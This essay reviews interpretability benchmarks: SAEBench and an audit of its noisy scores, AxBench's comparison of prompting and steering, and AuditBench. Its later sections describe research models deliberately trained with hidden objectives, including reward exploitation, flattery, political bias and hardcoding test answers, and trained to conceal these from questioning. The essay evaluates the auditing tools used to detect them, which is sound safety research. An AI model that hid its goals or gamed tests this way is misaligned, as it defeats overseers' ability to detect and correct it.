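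*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested the proxies by scoring more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One measure checks for absorption. Another swaps features between cities and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. A third removes dangerous biological knowledge and checks whether the model retains its other knowledge.

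Better scores on the proxies did not reliably bring better scores on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were slightly worse than the leading designs at reconstruction, but they came first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger SAEs were generally better at reconstruction and had features that were easier to describe. In most designs, larger SAEs were also worse at keeping separate concepts apart, although Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided this problem.

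The ranking did not fully carry over from Gemma 2 to Pythia, a much smaller model, where Matryoshka no longer had an advantage on one measure of how well SAEs separate concepts. Karvonen and colleagues think Pythia may not represent the concepts well enough to test. They also decline to combine the eight measures into one score, contrary to the Center for AI Safety's advice to benchmark makers, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

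### When the measures themselves failed

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's scores, including one that the suite had added after publication. Chanin had also worked on SAEBench. Two of the scores did badly:

- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example with only male doctors. The test deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
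- *Targeted probe perturbation* deletes the features most associated with one profession. The classifier for that profession should get worse, and the classifiers for other professions should not.

Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the threshold is about $3.93s$.

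| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection on 113 datasets, with five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Ease of describing features | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Concept detection on five datasets, with one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, deleting 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, deleting 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

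In the last row, the threshold is nearly as large as the score. When Chanin deleted 500 features, both faulty measures fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

Chanin also generated artificial activity from 16,384 known features, so the correct answer was known. The spurious correlation removal test ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 500 features, its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality. A researcher who tuned an SAE to raise that score would probably have made the SAE worse.

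Matryoshka won two of its five first places on these measures. The other three were for absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and for attribute swapping and concept detection, which did better in the audit. The case for Matryoshka is therefore weaker but still reasonable.

Small improvements are harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each, and only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance variation. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, the kind of proxy that SAEBench was meant to supplement. On several other scores, the best variant was different for each starting point. Speech researchers could keep any change that lowered the error rate, but an SAE researcher who used most of these scores the same way would often keep changes that only seemed to help by chance.

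Chanin thinks the problem can be solved. The most reliable score used 113 datasets, compared with five in the original version, and more carefully chosen classifier settings. It still separated variants of one design poorly.

### Prompting against steering

The SAEBench measures mostly compare SAEs with one another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them with simpler methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four locations in two Gemma 2 models. In *concept detection*, a method has to identify which passages contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In *steering*, it has to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request.

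The detection score is the probability that a method rates a passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. For steering, a language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/\ell}$$

where $c$, $r$ and $\ell$ are the marks for concept, request and fluency. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer with a zero for any of them gets zero overall, so a model cannot score by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" forever.

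| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

*Difference in means* is one of the simplest interpretability methods. It averages the model's activity on passages that contain a concept, subtracts the average on passages that don't, and uses the result as the direction for that concept. It beat SAEs on both tasks with only 144 labelled examples per concept.

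The table also shows that a method that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily control it well. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity, was among the best methods at detection and one of the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score by 0.22 but slightly lowered their steering score. A benchmark with only one of the two tasks would have misrepresented these methods.

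A high score on the detection task is little evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept, because a program that only counts words scored 0.914 without looking inside the model. Wu and colleagues say the program exploits statistical quirks in text written by language models.

SAEs also depended on labels that another program had written for their features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, which partly explains the poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?* by matching features to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and keeping the best matches. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

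The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen used the old LoRA score, from a different set of concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. But the gap between SAEs and prompting in how well the output expressed the concept mostly closed, and simpler concepts alone would not explain that. At least part of the SAEs' failure in AxBench apparently came from poor labelling, so a researcher who attributed the original score entirely to the SAE features would have been mistaken.

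### Searching for planted faults

AxBench specifies the concept in advance, but someone checking a model for hidden faults doesn't know what to look for. Casper and colleagues' 2023 trojan benchmark was an early test of this kind of search. They also tested 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image on a much easier task. The images already contained the trigger, but the tools still often failed to identify it.

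Samuel Marks and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2025. They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded, then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate. Three of the teams found it. An exercise like this is realistic, but it provides little evidence about which tool helped a team succeed, and a team cannot repeat it after learning the answer.

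*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the test. It contains 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of flattering the user. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

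The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times per model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
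|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied attempts to make it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that it must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second language model to write varied inputs, without looking inside the model being tested. Tools that do look inside the model helped in some cases. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

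Sheshadri and colleagues found that the ranking of tools depended heavily on how they had trained the models. Giving a model text to continue worked best on models trained on documents, where the tool resembles the training. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of training best imitates an accidental fault, so it is unclear which ranking an auditor should trust.

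The agent caused some of the failures. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE picked up features related to the format of programming problems, a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Because AuditBench scores a tool and an agent together, a stronger agent might change how the tools rank.

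SAEs were sometimes useful. On one model that was biased against regulating AI, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 by chatting alone and in eight with an SAE. But two of the outside tools each succeeded in 15 runs. The scoring is lenient, since up to nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. A company that investigated every guess would waste much of its time on false leads.

### Scorers who also compete

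The researchers who build these benchmarks often also develop methods that are tested on them. Michael Hanna and Yonatan Belinkov, who helped create MIB, had helped develop the circuit method that scored best on it, and Atticus Geiger, who co-led MIB, had helped develop distributed alignment search. Neel Nanda worked on both SAEBench and Matryoshka SAEs. Dana Arad and Belinkov, two organisers of the BlackboxNLP contest, co-wrote the entry with the strongest CMD scores.

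Benchmark designers may also enter their own methods simply because few people know the subject well enough to do either job. AxBench included its own method, ReFT-r1, and reported that prompting beat it. But people know how to get the best out of a method they invented, and may not put the same effort into a rival's. MIB's private test set protects against tuning to the answers, but not against this uneven skill and effort. Entries from outside researchers protect against it better, but there have been few so far.

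### How the results affected research on sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. According to Chanin, the team's findings on a safety-related classification task agreed with AxBench and with a study in which ordinary classifiers outperformed ones built on SAE features. By the end of the year, the team was arguing that interpretability researchers should be more pragmatic, choosing a practical problem and checking whether their methods help solve it.

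This looks like a common task working as intended, although DeepMind had run its own test and might have reached the same decision without any public benchmark. The benchmarks probably made the decision easier to defend and encouraged other groups to take it seriously. Research on SAEs also continued. DeepMind released a successor to its public collection of SAEs in the same year, and in 2026 researchers were still proposing better ways to label and score them.

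### Removing weak methods or rewarding control

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because their features looked meaningful. Benchmarks may then have done for interpretability what ImageNet did for computer vision, by showing that they performed worse than alternatives that need less compute. A less favourable interpretation is that the benchmarks rewarded researchers for controlling a model's behaviour, which doesn't require understanding it.

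AxBench's steering task supports the less flattering reading. Prompting performed best, and a prompt reveals nothing about what happens inside the model. The task also did not measure the main appeal of SAEs, which is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues point out that the supervised methods in their comparison require a concept chosen in advance.

But SAEs also did poorly on benchmarks where control was not the aim. MIB's variable track tests whether a method can locate a variable inside a model, and SAE features did no better than neurons. SAEs also added little on AuditBench, where the task is to discover something unknown. Chanin cites further work in which random features matched trained SAEs on three kinds of test, and in which only about 30% of features reappeared when researchers retrained the same SAE from a different starting point. The benchmarks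 therefore justified lowering expectations of SAEs as general-purpose tools, although they are too noisy to settle which design is best.

The worry about control applies more to the methods that scored best. MIB's best circuit method returns a list of connections, and researchers still have to work out what they compute. Distributed alignment search can only confirm an algorithm that researchers already had in mind. After ten years of competing on these leaderboards, the field could be very good at locating mechanisms but still poor at explaining them.

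Researchers still seem far from agreeing on what to score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the field's standards as "still evolving" and proposes its own evaluation framework. It also says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Testing this would require a benchmark with models whose faults do not show up in conversation. AuditBench comes closest, but the tools that most often found its planted behaviours worked by getting the models to talk.
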